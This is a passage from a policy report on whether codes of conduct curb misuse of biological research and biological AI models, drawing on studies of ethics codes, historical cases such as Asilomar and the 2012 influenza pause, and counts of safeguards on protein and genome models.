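Researchers outside biosecurity have studied codes more directly. Kaptein and Schwartz (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Business Codes*, reviewed 79 empirical studies of company codes. About a third found that codes were effective, another third found no significant relationship, and most of the others reported weak or mixed results. Kaptein and Schwartz blamed much of the disagreement on inconsistent definitions and poor methods. Comparing companies with and without codes can be particularly misleading. A company may adopt a code after a scandal, which would make codes look useless, or because its managers were already careful, which would make codes look more effective than they are.

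*Bad Apples, Bad Cases, and Bad Barrels* (Kish-Gephart, Harrison and Treviño, 2010), a later analysis that combined decades of research on unethical choices at work, helps to explain these mixed results. After allowing for other features of the workplace, it found that having a code made no detectable difference, but that people made fewer unethical choices where employers enforced one. This supports the people who want penalties. However, most of the underlying studies are surveys, and employers that enforce their codes probably do other things well too, which may explain some of the difference.

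The experiment closest to model developers' situation tested the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the largest society for computer scientists. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018), in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, gave 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers 11 short scenarios involving ethical decisions. They told some participants to consider the ACM code, but these participants' answers did not differ detectably from those of a control group.

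This result seriously challenges the hope that sending programmers a code will be enough, but the experiment had clear limits. With 168 participants, it could have missed a small effect. They made imaginary decisions after seeing the code once, with no colleagues to discuss it with and no consequences for ignoring it. Many may also have already known the right answer to an everyday ethical question. Computer scientists are less familiar with the risks of releasing a genome model, so a code might teach them more about those.

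Training has a somewhat better record. *Interventions to Prevent Misconduct and Promote Integrity in Research and Publication* (Marusic et al., 2016) reviewed 31 studies with more than 9,500 participants. Training had some effect on attitudes, but its effects on knowledge were minimal or faded quickly, and the reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as very low. The most encouraging results on conduct were for plagiarism, which generally fell after training with practical exercises or text-matching software, though not in every study. Unlike biological misuse, plagiarism is common and an examiner can find it by comparing two texts.

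In a randomised trial, Plemmons and colleagues (2020) had whole laboratories work through a project on authorship and data management together. More than four months later, their members reported better discussions of research ethics than members of laboratories that had not yet had the training. The trial measured perceptions, not conduct, but the effect lasted longer than many effects of classroom teaching. Greene and colleagues identify laboratory meetings as a key place where scientists pass on norms, but large majorities of the scientists they surveyed said that their meetings never or almost never covered deliberate misuse or dangerous information.

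### Why nobody can count prevented attacks

No study has measured whether a biosecurity code reduces misuse, and it is hard to see how one could. Suppose, using invented figures, that serious misuse would happen on average once every ten years without a code and half as often with one. The chance of a decade without incidents would be about 37 per cent without the code and 61 per cent with it, so such a decade would be only weak evidence that the code had worked. New laws and better DNA screening during those ten years could also explain the lack of incidents, and some misuse might never be detected.

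This limitation applies equally to laws and DNA screening, so it is not a reason to prefer them to codes. But a screening company can at least test whether its system stops a harmless imitation of a dangerous order. Codes need a similar intermediate measure. For model developers, the obvious measures are what they test, what they release and to whom.

### What might make a code work better

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the American government, spent several years working on how to write and spread codes. Its first working group on the subject, set up in 2005, analysed 70 codes from various professions and found that only two alluded to dual-use problems. The board concluded in *Enhancing Responsible Science* that having a code does not guarantee compliance. In its view, a code's success depends on its content, the commitment of leaders, and whether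 it becomes part of an organisation's routine. This is plausible, but the group studied the texts of codes, which reveal little about how people behave under them.

The working group also consulted scientists, administrators and ethicists in focus groups. Most said codes had affected them personally for the better, but they disagreed about how much codes influence behaviour in general. People who agree to discuss codes may be more likely than others to have benefited from one.

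In 2010 a second working group looked at how far codes had spread. Staff checked 50 associations online and found 14 with a dual-use code, a related statement or a stated plan to write a code. The board called this a notable increase from the five societies with codes in 2006, but the later count also includes statements and plans. The board acknowledged that it could not tell from this check whether members knew about or used the codes.

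NSABB advised each institution to name people to champion the code, set aside money for it, and discuss it at existing events such as student orientation and laboratory meetings. It also recommended that as many people as possible help with the drafting, because drafting a code teaches people about the problem. This affects the choice between extending the Tianjin Guidelines and letting developers write their own code. If much of a code's benefit comes from writing it, developers who receive a finished text will miss that benefit, and so will everyone who joins the field later.

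The evidence for particular additions to a code varies a good deal:

- **Training** has the best support, including randomised trials, but mostly for attitudes and for misconduct that is easy to detect. In biosecurity it also has a problem of scale, since Millett, Dando and Shang (2024), in *Biological Security Education Needs Constant and Systematic Promotion*, describe the efforts so far as fragmented.
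- **Leaders' example** has only correlations behind it. In Greene and colleagues' survey, four of six faculty members considered the release of dangerous information as often as they thought a scientist should, compared with 4 of 22 junior researchers and staff. Faculty may simply have more reason to think about publication.
- **Reporting channels** rest mainly on expert judgement. NSABB wanted codes to explain how to report misconduct and how to protect those who do. In the National Research Council survey, 1 per cent of respondents had ever contacted a journal editor about a security concern in a manuscript, which could mean that such concerns are rare or that reviewers don't recognise them.
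- **Penalties** have support from research on companies, and the small survey on select agent rules points the same way. Nobody appears to have tested them in a biosecurity code.

Surveys of specialists cannot settle these questions. *Bridging biosafety and biosecurity gaps* describes a 2024 survey that reached 1,096 people connected with biosafety, mostly in the United States, and received 541 replies, a far higher response rate than the National Research Council achieved. But its questions on effectiveness covered only respondents' perceptions. Even Xue's presentation from Tianjin University, *Developing Biosecurity Education for Life Science Researchers*, lists "the lack of empirical evidence" alongside scientists' lack of awareness.

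### A trial for model developers

A group of research funders could learn much more by running a randomised trial. They would recruit teams about to start training a biological AI model, including teams led by computer scientists and teams outside the United States and Europe. They should randomise whole teams, not individuals, because colleagues would soon share a code that only one of them had received.

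The trial needs four groups to separate the effect of a code from the effect of enforcement. The first would carry on as usual. Members of the second would be trained in a specific code and sign it. The third would have no code, but an outside reviewer would have to approve each team's plan for testing and release before the funder made its final payment. The fourth would have both the code and the reviewer. If only the teams with a reviewer behaved differently, the case for binding conditions would be much stronger. If teams with both did better than teams with a reviewer alone, the code would be helping, perhaps because people cooperate more willingly with a check they understand.

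The researchers would measure three of the four outcomes. Six months after the training, they would ask team members, without warning, what the code requires. They would also give them realistic decisions to make about releasing a model. Then they would follow each model to publication and record which data the team had left out, what it had tested and whether it had published the weights. Assessors who didn't know which group a team belonged to should compile this record from documents, including private test records, rather than from the team's memory.

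They would also need to examine the models. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model* points out that a catalogue can record whether a developer reports safeguards, but not necessarily what the model enables. A team could write an excellent risk statement without changing the model it releases. Assessors could compare the models on safe substitute tasks, such as predicting mutations in harmless viruses, and check how easily further training restores abilities that the developers tried to remove.

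The main obstacle is the number of teams the trial would need. According to Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models*, 2.5 per cent of the models in its database have documented risk assessments, and 60 per cent of those are general-purpose language models, which leaves specialised models at roughly 1 per cent. To detect a rise from 1 to 10 per cent by the usual statistical standards, the trial would need about 100 teams in each of its four groups, or 400 in all. To detect a rise to 5 per cent, it would need about 285 in each, or more than 1,100 in all, and Epoch's whole database contains little more than a thousand models. The trial could therefore clearly detect only a large effect. A code with a small effect would be of limited use anyway, because a single release can undo the restraint of many other teams.

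For the same reason, the researchers should report the behaviour of the least careful teams as well as the average. They should also record any harm the code does, such as delayed publications, useful models that never appear, and foreign colleagues excluded from teams. Careful teams would probably be the most willing to join the study, which would make any code look less necessary than it is. Funders could reduce this problem by introducing the code to all their grant holders in random order over two or three years, with the teams still waiting as the comparison.

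## Times when scientists' own rules were put to the test

No funder has run a trial like that. The nearest substitute is the record of what scientists did when their own rules required them to give something up. The record is skewed toward famous meetings and scandals, because researchers who quietly dropped a bad idea left nothing for historians to find. But it covers real decisions with careers at stake, which the surveys and experiments mostly do not.

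### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1976

In the early 1970s biochemists learned to make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different species. Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford University was preparing to combine bacterial genes with genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters. In June 1971 Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, telephoned Berg to object. He feared that the virus genes might end up in *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Berg could not rule out a danger to his staff, and he postponed the experiment.

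Three years after pausing his own recombinant DNA work, Berg asked other scientists to pause theirs. In a letter in *Science* on 26 July 1974, he and several colleagues, including James Watson, called for a moratorium on the research until an international conference had assessed the hazards. The president of the US National Academy of Sciences had sought Berg's advice, but the letter had no legal force, and many scientists protested. Even so, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the moratorium was "universally observed". This is hard to confirm because nobody audited it, but a breach would have been difficult to hide for long, since the main reward for such an experiment was publishing it.

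About 150 scientists met at the Asilomar conference centre in California in February 1975, joined by lawyers and 16 journalists. They agreed, though not unanimously, to resume recombinant DNA experiments under strict conditions. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned their recommendations into guidelines in July 1976. These were far more specific than the Tianjin Guidelines. For each type of experiment, they specified the laboratory precautions, which ranged from ordinary good practice to airlocks and showers, and the type of bacterium to use. Some experiments required a weakened strain of which only about one cell in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory.

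The 1976 NIH guidelines suited researchers who were new to microbes. They specified the room and the strain, so a biochemist could follow them without good judgement about germs. Fredrickson (1991), who directed NIH when it issued the guidelines, recalls in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that many molecular biologists had received only rudimentary instruction in handling dangerous germs, and that people drew up cultures by mouth through a pipette with a cotton plug. The computer scientists who now train genome models are newcomers in much the same way.

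Congress considered several bills on recombinant DNA and passed none. The National Library of Medicine credits scientists' sense of professional obligation for their compliance, but adds that NIH funded the vast majority of projects and could withhold its support. Nobody can separate the effect of professional obligation from that of NIH funding after July 1976. Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, lost federal grants after he put recombinant DNA into two patients abroad in 1980 without the required approval.

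The purely voluntary stage lasted two years, and from the start scientists expected the Asilomar conference to let them resume their research. The organisers also kept biological weapons off the agenda. Asilomar is evidence of how scientists treat the risk of accidents, where a person who ignores the rule is usually the first in danger, while a developer who publishes a risky model does not face that danger.

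### The influenza pause of 2012

By 2011, Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin had each altered bird flu viruses to spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people. On 20 January 2012, they and 37 other influenza researchers announced a 60-day pause on work that might make the H5N1 virus spread more easily among mammals.

Researchers faced no penalty for breaking the pause, but governments were watching closely. NSABB, the American advisory board, had asked the journals to leave out key details of both studies, and the Dutch government made Fouchier obtain an export licence before he could publish. The pause was planned for 60 days but lasted a year. In January 2013 the researchers declared it over in countries that had decided their conditions for the work. Researchers with American funding waited for new funding rules, which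 came the following month.

No signatory is known to have broken the pause, which is impressive in a competitive field. But Fouchier and Kawaoka had already done the experiments that caused the dispute, and both papers appeared in full during the pause. The signatories therefore gave up a year of follow-up work but not the discovery itself. They also never accepted that the research was wrong, and their statement defended its value for public health, so the pause did not resolve the main disagreement.

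*Promoting responsible science and CBRN security through codes of conduct and education* (Novossiolova and Martellini, 2019) reports that the Dutch academy, whose code had not prevented the dispute, responded in 2013 by placing primary responsibility for dual-use risks on researchers and others in the "knowledge chain". The academy also recommended covering the code repeatedly in education and training.

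The U.S. government, by contrast, stopped funding some of these experiments in 2014, allowed them again under review in 2017, and has now banned federal money for the most dangerous. *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) covers work that makes a biological agent more transmissible or changes which hosts it infects, if the consequences for society could be serious. A scientist whose project turns into banned work must stop at once and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. If the scientist fails to recognise and report such work, the agency can withdraw its funding. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), the virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a long-standing critic of the ferret experiments, reads the policy as ruling them out.

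The policy does not cover privately funded research, and the government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop such work. The policy also allows scientists to build computational models, and even design novel biological agents on a computer, unless the work involves a foreign country, institution or person on an American list of concern. The five researchers with the genome model could train it on a federal grant and publish the weights without breaching this policy, provided their partner university was not in a listed country. The model's capabilities would matter under the policy only once somebody proposed to build one of its designs.

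### The gene-edited children of 2018

In December 2015, the national academies of the United States, Britain and China convened a summit in Washington. Its organisers said it would be irresponsible to edit the genes of embryos for use in pregnancy until scientists had resolved the safety questions and society had reached a broad consensus. The statement was not binding. Chinese ministry guidelines from 2003 prohibited the practice but did not specify a criminal penalty.

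In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced the birth of twin girls whose genomes he had edited as embryos to try to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese investigators concluded that he had raised his own money and deliberately evaded oversight, and that someone had forged the ethical approval. A third child with an edited genome had been born by the time a court sentenced him to three years in prison in December 2019. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans, and some had tried to talk him out of them, but none raised a public alarm.

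As the news broke, a journal published a code that He Jiankui had written with members of his team, setting out five ethical principles for altering embryos. The journal later retracted the article because He and his co-authors had not disclosed their clinical work.

As far as anyone knows, every other laboratory able to implant edited embryos had followed the guidance, but their restraint did nothing to prevent He Jiankui's experiment. The guidance gave scientists a shared standard, and they condemned him within days, but people who knew beforehand had no obvious place to report him. The guidance was also less firm than it looked, because a 2017 report from the American academies accepted that clinical trials might one day be permissible under strict conditions, which an ambitious scientist could read as encouragement. China made implanting edited embryos a specific crime in 2021.

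### The call not to create mirror life

Living things build their proteins almost entirely from "left-handed" amino acids, although mirror-image versions exist. A mirror bacterium would have all such molecules reversed. Immune systems, predators and most antibiotics depend on the shapes of molecules, so they might fail against it. If a mirror bacterium escaped, it could cause untreatable infections in people, animals and plants.

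In December 2024, 38 scientists in nine countries urged in *Science* that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerged that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous. The WHO's *Questions and answers on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026) explains that the request covers even organisms with built-in safeguards. At first, its only support was a 299-page technical report and the scientists' reputations, which carried more weight than usual because several of them had previously hoped to create mirror life themselves.

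Funders responded fairly quickly. In 2019 the US National Science Foundation had awarded $4 million to a group that aimed to build mirror cells, and Chinese and European funders had supported related work. The journalist Tom Ireland reports in *Danger in the mirror* (2026) that researchers have since scaled back or abandoned these projects, and that several American funders have ruled out paying for the creation of mirror life. Britain's main public funder took the smaller step of adding mirror biology to its guidance on research open to misuse. In February 2025 nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a similar appeal after a meeting at Asilomar, according to Think Global Health. The American policy of July 2026 includes mirror organisms in its funding ban.

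Signatories of the appeal say they know of no scientist now trying to create mirror life. According to the WHO document, however, scientists have begun early work towards mirror bacteria, which may refer to the older projects or to research on components. Nobody could break the rule today, since the capability is probably at least a decade away. Scientists also give up little by obeying it. WHO sees few foreseeable benefits of mirror life beyond satisfying curiosity, because chemists can make useful mirror molecules without a living cell.

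The difficult decisions are about the steps that lead to a complete mirror organism. A mirror ribosome, a mirror-image version of the machine that makes proteins in cells, would make long-lasting drugs easier to manufacture, but it would also bring scientists much closer to making a mirror bacterium. Paul-Enguerrand Fady of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, told Ireland that he would rather nobody built one, but could accept it if nobody then put it into a cell. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* reports that scientists have not agreed on where research should stop and that there is no binding global ban. The National University of Singapore co-hosted a conference on these questions on 28 and 29 September 2026.

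The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) recommends negotiating an international code of conduct, along with voluntary commitments by scientists and funders. Sana Zakaria of the research institute RAND Europe is less confident in self-regulation. She told Ireland that many experts initially thought self-regulation might be enough, but reacted very differently after her team took them through scenarios of how mirror life could arise.

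### The Hague Ethical Guidelines

Supporters of the Tianjin Guidelines often cite chemistry as a precedent. In its appeal before the 2022 Review Conference, the InterAcademy Partnership called The Hague Ethical Guidelines of 2015 a successful endeavour and hoped for "a similar influence" in biology.

Chemists drafted the Hague guidelines under the auspices of the chemical weapons treaty's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). ICCA, an international council of chemical industry associations, counts 39 drafters from 29 countries. The guidelines are about as general as the Tianjin Guidelines. Under them, chemists should protect materials and equipment from theft, know the law, and report misuse to the authorities, while supervisors should ensure their staff do no harm. In 2015 the treaty's member states acknowledged the guidelines as "an important step"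 (Novossiolova and Martellini), which is much weaker than adopting them.

Chemical organisations then began to support the guidelines. The board of the German Chemical Society (GDCh) declared its support in September 2015. The International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry (IUPAC) followed in 2016 and encouraged its member organisations to take note of the guidelines when writing or reviewing their own codes. ICCA endorsed them in 2018, and an association of chemical traders had done so by early 2022, according to OPCW (2022). The disarmament website The Trench reports that members of OPCW's advisory board on education promoted the guidelines among chemical societies. OPCW was still distributing a brochure, *The Hague Ethical Guidelines* (2025), a decade after the drafting.

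The guidelines also led to a Global Chemists' Code of Ethics, which 30 scientists from 18 countries drafted from the guidelines' main elements at a 2016 workshop in Kuala Lumpur. The American Chemical Society organised the workshop and the US State Department funded it (OPCW, 2016). Supporters of a Tianjin supplement for model developers hope for something very similar.

The guidelines' claimed success is that they were endorsed and distributed. The evidence that they were taught is thinner. The InterAcademy Partnership states that major professional associations incorporated them into chemists' training, but gives no number of courses or students. There appears to be no evidence on whether they changed chemists' conduct. Nobody seems to have compared what chemists did before and after 2015, or chemists who knew the guidelines with chemists who did not.

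It would be hard for a study of conduct to isolate the effect of the guidelines, because chemists in 193 countries also work under national laws, export controls and a treaty with inspectors. Syrian government forces kept using chemical weapons after 2015, but that is little evidence for or against the guidelines, since their drafters were mostly addressing ordinary chemists. Thirty-six European chemical societies jointly condemned the use of chlorine in Syria in 2016, but they might well have done so without any guidelines.

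The InterAcademy Partnership names OPCW's support as one reason for the Hague text's success, and this is where the comparison with biology is weakest. OPCW has hundreds of staff and deals regularly with chemical companies. The Biological Weapons Convention has a support unit of a few people, and most model developers have never had reason to deal with it. An endorsement by the Convention's States Parties would give the Tianjin Guidelines more prestige, but it would not provide staff to promote them the way OPCW staff promoted the Hague text for ten years.

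### The DNA companies' code

Companies that make DNA to order have a voluntary code that costs money to follow. In 2009 five of them founded the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common screening protocol. Two of the five had earlier proposed a cheaper, software-only check. Critics objected that it would miss too much, and the Consortium's protocol requires a human expert to review suspicious matches.

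Consortium members screen every gene order and customer, and promise to keep records for years and refer worrying orders to the authorities. The Consortium now has several dozen members and has long estimated that they hold about 80 per cent of the world's gene synthesis capacity. Companies outside the Consortium are not bound by its rules. Some screen anyway, and others may attract customers because they ask fewer questions.

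Companies have commercial reasons to follow the code. A company that supplied a terrorist would be ruined, and large customers such as drug companies prefer reputable suppliers. Laboratories that follow the protein design commitments must buy from companies that screen. But screening takes staff time, delays deliveries and sometimes loses a sale, while the price of DNA keeps falling. Outside tests have found that some companies, including members, filled orders they should have questioned.

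The code has still achieved more than most of the others, because a large part of the industry now pays for checks that few laws required when the code began. But an expelled company can keep selling DNA, so many of the code's admirers also want mandatory screening.

### The Soviet programme after 1972

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972 and was one of its three depositary governments. In the following two years it began a large expansion of its secret weapons programme, partly under cover of the civilian organisation Biopreparat. Soviet biologists attended the 1975 Asilomar meeting, and senior scientists in the Soviet Union had used the promise of the new genetics to win political support for weapons work. By the 1980s the programme employed tens of thousands of people.

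The Soviet biological weapons programme violated international law, which is stronger than any code of conduct. But the Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, and the state that had accepted it controlled the scientists' pay, housing and freedom to travel. Many staff knew only their own part of the work. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later recalled being told that the Americans were cheating too. An accidental release of anthrax killed at least 66 people in Sverdlovsk in 1979, and the government blamed contaminated meat. Outsiders learned the programme's true scale only after the scientist Vladimir Pasechnik defected to Britain in 1989.

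This history, which critics cite against codes, counts equally against a treaty without verification. Revill and colleagues record that Sue Meek, who chaired the planning of the Zagreb workshop on dual-use research, told participants there was no point in introducing a code where an organisation did not value compliance. Biopreparat was the extreme case, an employer whose purpose was to violate the treaty. A code for model developers would be just as ineffective inside a state weapons programme, but that is not a fair standard for judging it.

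### Open-weight models beside the other cases

The cases differ in how many people had to comply, how others would find out about a breach, who controlled the money, and what people gave up by holding back.

| Case | Who had to comply | How a breach would become known | Who paid for the work | Cost of restraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Laboratories with a new technique | Publication | Mostly NIH | Months of delay |
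| Bird flu | A few dozen specialists | Publication | Mostly governments | A year of follow-up work |
| Gene-edited children | Any capable embryo laboratory | Announcement after a birth | He Jiankui raised his own funds | Being first |
| Mirror life | A few advanced laboratories | Probably publication | Public and private funders | Very little so far |
| Hague guidelines | Chemists everywhere | Often nothing would reveal it | Employers of all kinds | Very little |
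| DNA screening | DNA companies | Outside tests | Customers | Staff time and lost sales |
| Soviet programme | One government | Defectors | The same government | Giving up a weapon |
| Open-weight biological models | Teams in dozens of countries | The release itself | Funders, universities and companies | Users, citations and collaborators |

Open-weight development is closer to embryo editing than to bird flu research in the number of people who can do it. Few teams can afford to train the largest genome models, and those teams might keep to a pause, much as 39 influenza researchers did. But far more people can retrain a published model, and they don't need anyone's agreement to do it.

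When a developer breaks a code by publishing a model's weights, the breach is unusually easy to see because publication is public. A developer who skips a safety test may leave no trace. Detecting a breach helps only if someone can still respond. A biologist who made a forbidden bacterium in 1975 could have destroyed the culture when colleagues objected, but the world learned of He Jiankui's experiment after the gene-edited twins were born. Publishing weights is just as irreversible as that experiment.

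Control of money is the condition that funders could most easily change. Academic teams depend on grants, as recombinant DNA laboratories did, but no single funder dominates the field as NIH did in 1976. The American government could apply more pressure than most funders, but it has excluded nearly all computational work from its new ban.

The greatest difficulty may be how much restraint requires people to give up. Scientists who paused recombinant DNA and influenza research expected to resume soon, and under the mirror life appeal, people would forgo something that hardly anyone needs. By contrast, a developer who withholds a model's weights may permanently lose users and citations. Most developers would lose much less under a narrower request. For example, leaving the genomes of viruses that infect people out of the training data makes little difference to a team that designs industrial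 enzymes.

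## What developers of biological AI models have done about misuse

Few developers of specialised biological AI models report any specific step to prevent misuse. The largest count comes from the research institute Epoch AI, whose database covers 1,196 models from September 2024 onwards. Only 3.2 per cent of them, or about 38 models, have a documented safeguard. About 21 of those are frontier language models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots, which Epoch AI included because people also use them for biology. Among the specialised models, the share is 1.4 per cent, or roughly 17 models.

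### What the counts include

Epoch AI searched three databases of scientific papers and got about 34,000 results. It used language models to pick out the papers that introduced a relevant model and to extract the details. Researchers then reviewed 72 notable models by hand and checked every entry that reported a safeguard. A safeguard counted only if the developer had done something concrete, such as removing dangerous sequences from the training data, testing the model for misuse before release or blocking harmful outputs. A statement that the benefits outweigh the risks did not count, which seems right, since a developer can write one without doing anything to prevent misuse.

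The method is more likely to undercount safeguards than to overcount them. Researchers checked the entries that listed a safeguard, but did not check most of the entries that listed none. A developer may also have run a private test, or posted conditions of use on a website without mentioning them in the paper.

Epoch AI describes restricted access as a safeguard, but its instructions to the language model that searched papers for safeguards had no category for it. About 45 models in the database are available only through an interface that the developer controls. Only about 22 are frontier language models, so more than 20 of the 45 must be specialised. Counting all of these could more than double the number of specialised models with a safeguard, but it would overstate the total, because many developers restrict access so that they can charge for it.

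Of the 17 specialised models with safeguards, eleven have protections that developers added after training, such as teaching the model to refuse or blocking certain outputs, and six have filtered training data. Epoch AI's specialised group includes research assistants built on chatbots, which can refuse a request made in words. If many of the eleven are assistants of this kind, even fewer than 17 models of proteins and genomes have safeguards.

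An earlier Epoch AI count gave a similar figure. *Announcing expanded biology AI coverage* (Villalobos and Atanasov, 2025) reported that fewer than 3 per cent of just over 360 models had safeguards, which were more common among the most capable models. (The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives 3 per cent of 375 tools, which is probably the same count.) The similar figures do not show that nothing changed between the two counts, because the lists cover different kinds of model. The earlier list favoured models at the frontier of capability, size or scientific impact, whereas the later one includes many obscure models and adds chatbots.

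The analysis of 1,107 tools that Chan and colleagues cite is the Global Risk Index, a joint project of RAND Europe and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools* (Zakaria, 2026) puts the total at 1,131. The analysts searched for tools in eight categories, from protein engineering to automated experiments, and chose 57 of the most advanced to score. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, they rated 13 of these "Red", meaning high concern, and 15 "Amber", meaning they need case-by-case review. The other 29 needed no immediate action.

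The Index rates how dangerous tools are, so it does not measure how many developers took precautions, but it does contain some evidence about openness. One of its best-known findings, that eight of the 13 red tools are fully open-source, is weaker than it looks because ease of access is part of a tool's score, which made open tools more likely to be rated red. The analysts also found no correlation between a tool's potential for misuse and how easy it was to get, and this finding doesn't have the same flaw. If developers were restricting tools in proportion to the danger, the most worrying ones should have been harder to obtain.

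The *Biosecurity Statements Repository* contains between 10 and 20 examples of what developers have said and done about misuse, as a reference for others who want to write a statement. The two volunteers who compiled it looked for developers who had addressed the subject, so the collection is useful for seeing what careful developers did, but it can't show how common such statements are.

### Four release decisions

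Google DeepMind and its sister company Isomorphic Labs announced AlphaFold 3 in May 2024. According to the Repository's entry, the developers evaluated the model for dual-use risk and said they had consulted more than 50 experts in biosecurity, research and industry. Scientists could log in to a website and use the model for free, but could not download it. Safety may have been one reason for this restriction, but Isomorphic Labs designs drugs commercially and also had an interest in keeping the model from competitors.

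In November 2024, after scientists protested, Google DeepMind published the code and let academics apply for the weights for non-commercial use. That same month a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology released Boltz-1, an open model of similar accuracy. Any protection from the original restriction therefore lasted about six months at most.

EvolutionaryScale, a company founded by former Meta researchers, released the protein model ESM3 in June 2024 in several sizes. It published the weights of the smallest for non-commercial use and controlled access to the larger ones by offering them through its own online service. Epoch AI reports that the developers filtered the open version's training data to exclude certain sequences from viruses and other pathogens. The developers also reported that this version was poor at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, as intended.

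The Arc Institute and its partners were more open with Evo 2, publishing its weights, code and training data in February 2025. The viruses they left out of the training data included those that infect people, animals and plants, and their tests confirmed that the model performed badly on such viruses. They described the omission as a safety measure but warned that further training on specific tasks might bypass it. Later work reported by Chan and colleagues showed that it could.

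The fourth case, Claude Opus 4.6, is a general-purpose model that Anthropic released in February 2026. Epoch AI lists it among the frontier models whose developers reported both a risk assessment and tests for dangerous biological capabilities. Anthropic has not published the model's weights, so the company can filter requests and answers and cut off a customer's access. Nearly all the frontier language models in the database have some such safeguard. The specialised models that Epoch AI singles out for their precautions, such as ESM3 and Evo 2, date from 2024 and 2025.

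Some of these developers had signed the 2024 protein design commitments, including Alexander Rives, a founder of EvolutionaryScale, and Brian Hie and Patrick Hsu of the Evo 2 team. Claude is not a protein design model, so the commitments do not cover its release.

In these cases, therefore, signing the commitments doesn't distinguish the cautious developers from the others. None of Google DeepMind's researchers was an early signatory, yet the company restricted AlphaFold 3 more tightly than the signatories restricted Evo 2. But the signatories left out data they could easily have included, and they tested whether leaving it out had worked. Evo 2's open release was also not a breach, since the commitments presume openness and the developers had tried to reduce the risk first.

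### Before and after March 2024

Developers were already using the main kinds of safeguard before anyone signed the commitments. Google DeepMind says in its statement on AlphaFold 3 that it held outside consultations for AlphaFold 2 several years earlier. In 2023, the company withheld the weights of AlphaMissense. The first Evo model was trained without the genomes of viruses that infect people, animals or plants, and its paper appeared in late February 2024, less than two weeks before the launch of the commitments.

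Defenders of the commitments can reply that the text grew out of the Seattle meeting of October 2023, so developers may have been acting on those discussions before there was anything to sign. A code can also be useful if it records what the most careful people already do and others then copy them. On that view, the commitments should be judged by whether precautions spread to more developers after March 2024.

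There is only slight evidence that they did. In February 2025, almost a year after the launch, Wheeler wrote in *Responsible AI in biotechnology* that nobody had publicly reported direct testing of how biological design tools could be misused. The developers of AlphaFold 3 and ESM3 had reported evaluations by then, so Wheeler presumably meant a stricter kind of test. Epoch AI's percentages imply that about nine specialised models in its database had some risk-related evaluation before release. That could be the beginning of a change, or a search of thousands of papers may simply have found evaluations that one scientist's review missed.

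The field-wide counts can't settle the matter because none compares the same kinds of model before and after March 2024. Epoch AI's larger database starts six months after the launch. Its earlier database covers older models, but the researchers chose those models by a different method and did not publish what share had safeguards in each year.

### Signatories and everyone else

Comparing signatories with other developers would be more informative. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison, although most of the material for it exists. The signatories' names are public, and Epoch AI's database lists each paper's authors. Epoch AI has removed the information on safeguards from the public version, but researchers with a legitimate interest can ask for it.

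Epoch AI recorded safeguards for only 17 of roughly 1,170 specialised models, which limits how much the commitments can have achieved. Suppose that signatories' laboratories produced 100 of these models, an invented figure but a modest one for 186 research leaders. Even if all 17 models with safeguards came from these laboratories, 83 of their 100 models would have none on record. The signatories may still have kept their promises, because they agreed to deal with "meaningful" risks, and a developer who privately concluded that a model had none could publish it without any safeguard that Epoch AI would count.

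Simply comparing signatories with non-signatories would also be unfair to both groups. Signatories mostly lead established laboratories, which may have had more contact with biosecurity specialists before 2024. These laboratories may also build more powerful models, which need safeguards more often. It would be better to compare each signatory's models from before and after signing, and to check whether the models of non-signatories doing similar work changed as much over the same period. If the share of models with precautions rose by ten percentage points among signatories and eight among the others, the commitments could explain at most a small part of the signatories' increase.

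Comparing only the safeguards of signatories and other developers would probably be inconclusive, because there are only 17 specialised models to study. Researchers could find more cases by checking whether each paper mentions misuse at all, which Epoch AI also recorded. Signatories who follow the suggestion to publish a statement of risks with new software should mention misuse more often than other developers. This is a weak measure of conduct, but it would at least show whether signatories remember what they signed.

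### Other reasons for caution

Precautions have become normal for frontier language models without the protein design commitments. About 95 per cent of such models in Epoch AI's database have safeguards. Anthropic and OpenAI published their own safety policies in 2023, and in May 2024 both joined other large AI companies in making voluntary commitments at a summit in Seoul. Voluntary promises may have helped here too, but they applied to a few rich companies that journalists and governments watch closely. These companies also keep most of their best models on their own computers, so they can filter and monitor use, which a university team that publishes its model's weights cannot do.

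Government attention may also have mattered for the largest biological models. The 2023 executive order set a threshold for biological models (see Peppin et al., 2025), which the largest version of EvolutionaryScale's ESM3 exceeded. The order didn't prescribe a particular filter, so it can't fully explain what EvolutionaryScale did, but it gave the company a reason to have an answer ready if officials asked about misuse.

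Commercial interest could also explain why a developer limits access to a model. NTI reports that biological training data is increasingly proprietary and that companies are moving advanced capabilities into managed-access programmes for business customers. Google DeepMind has restricted AlphaProteo, which designs proteins that bind to a chosen target, to selected researchers, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Outsiders can't tell from the restriction alone whether a company is worried about weapons or competitors. Leaving viruses out of the training data is better evidence of a safety motive, because it makes the product worse at some tasks and earns the company nothing directly.

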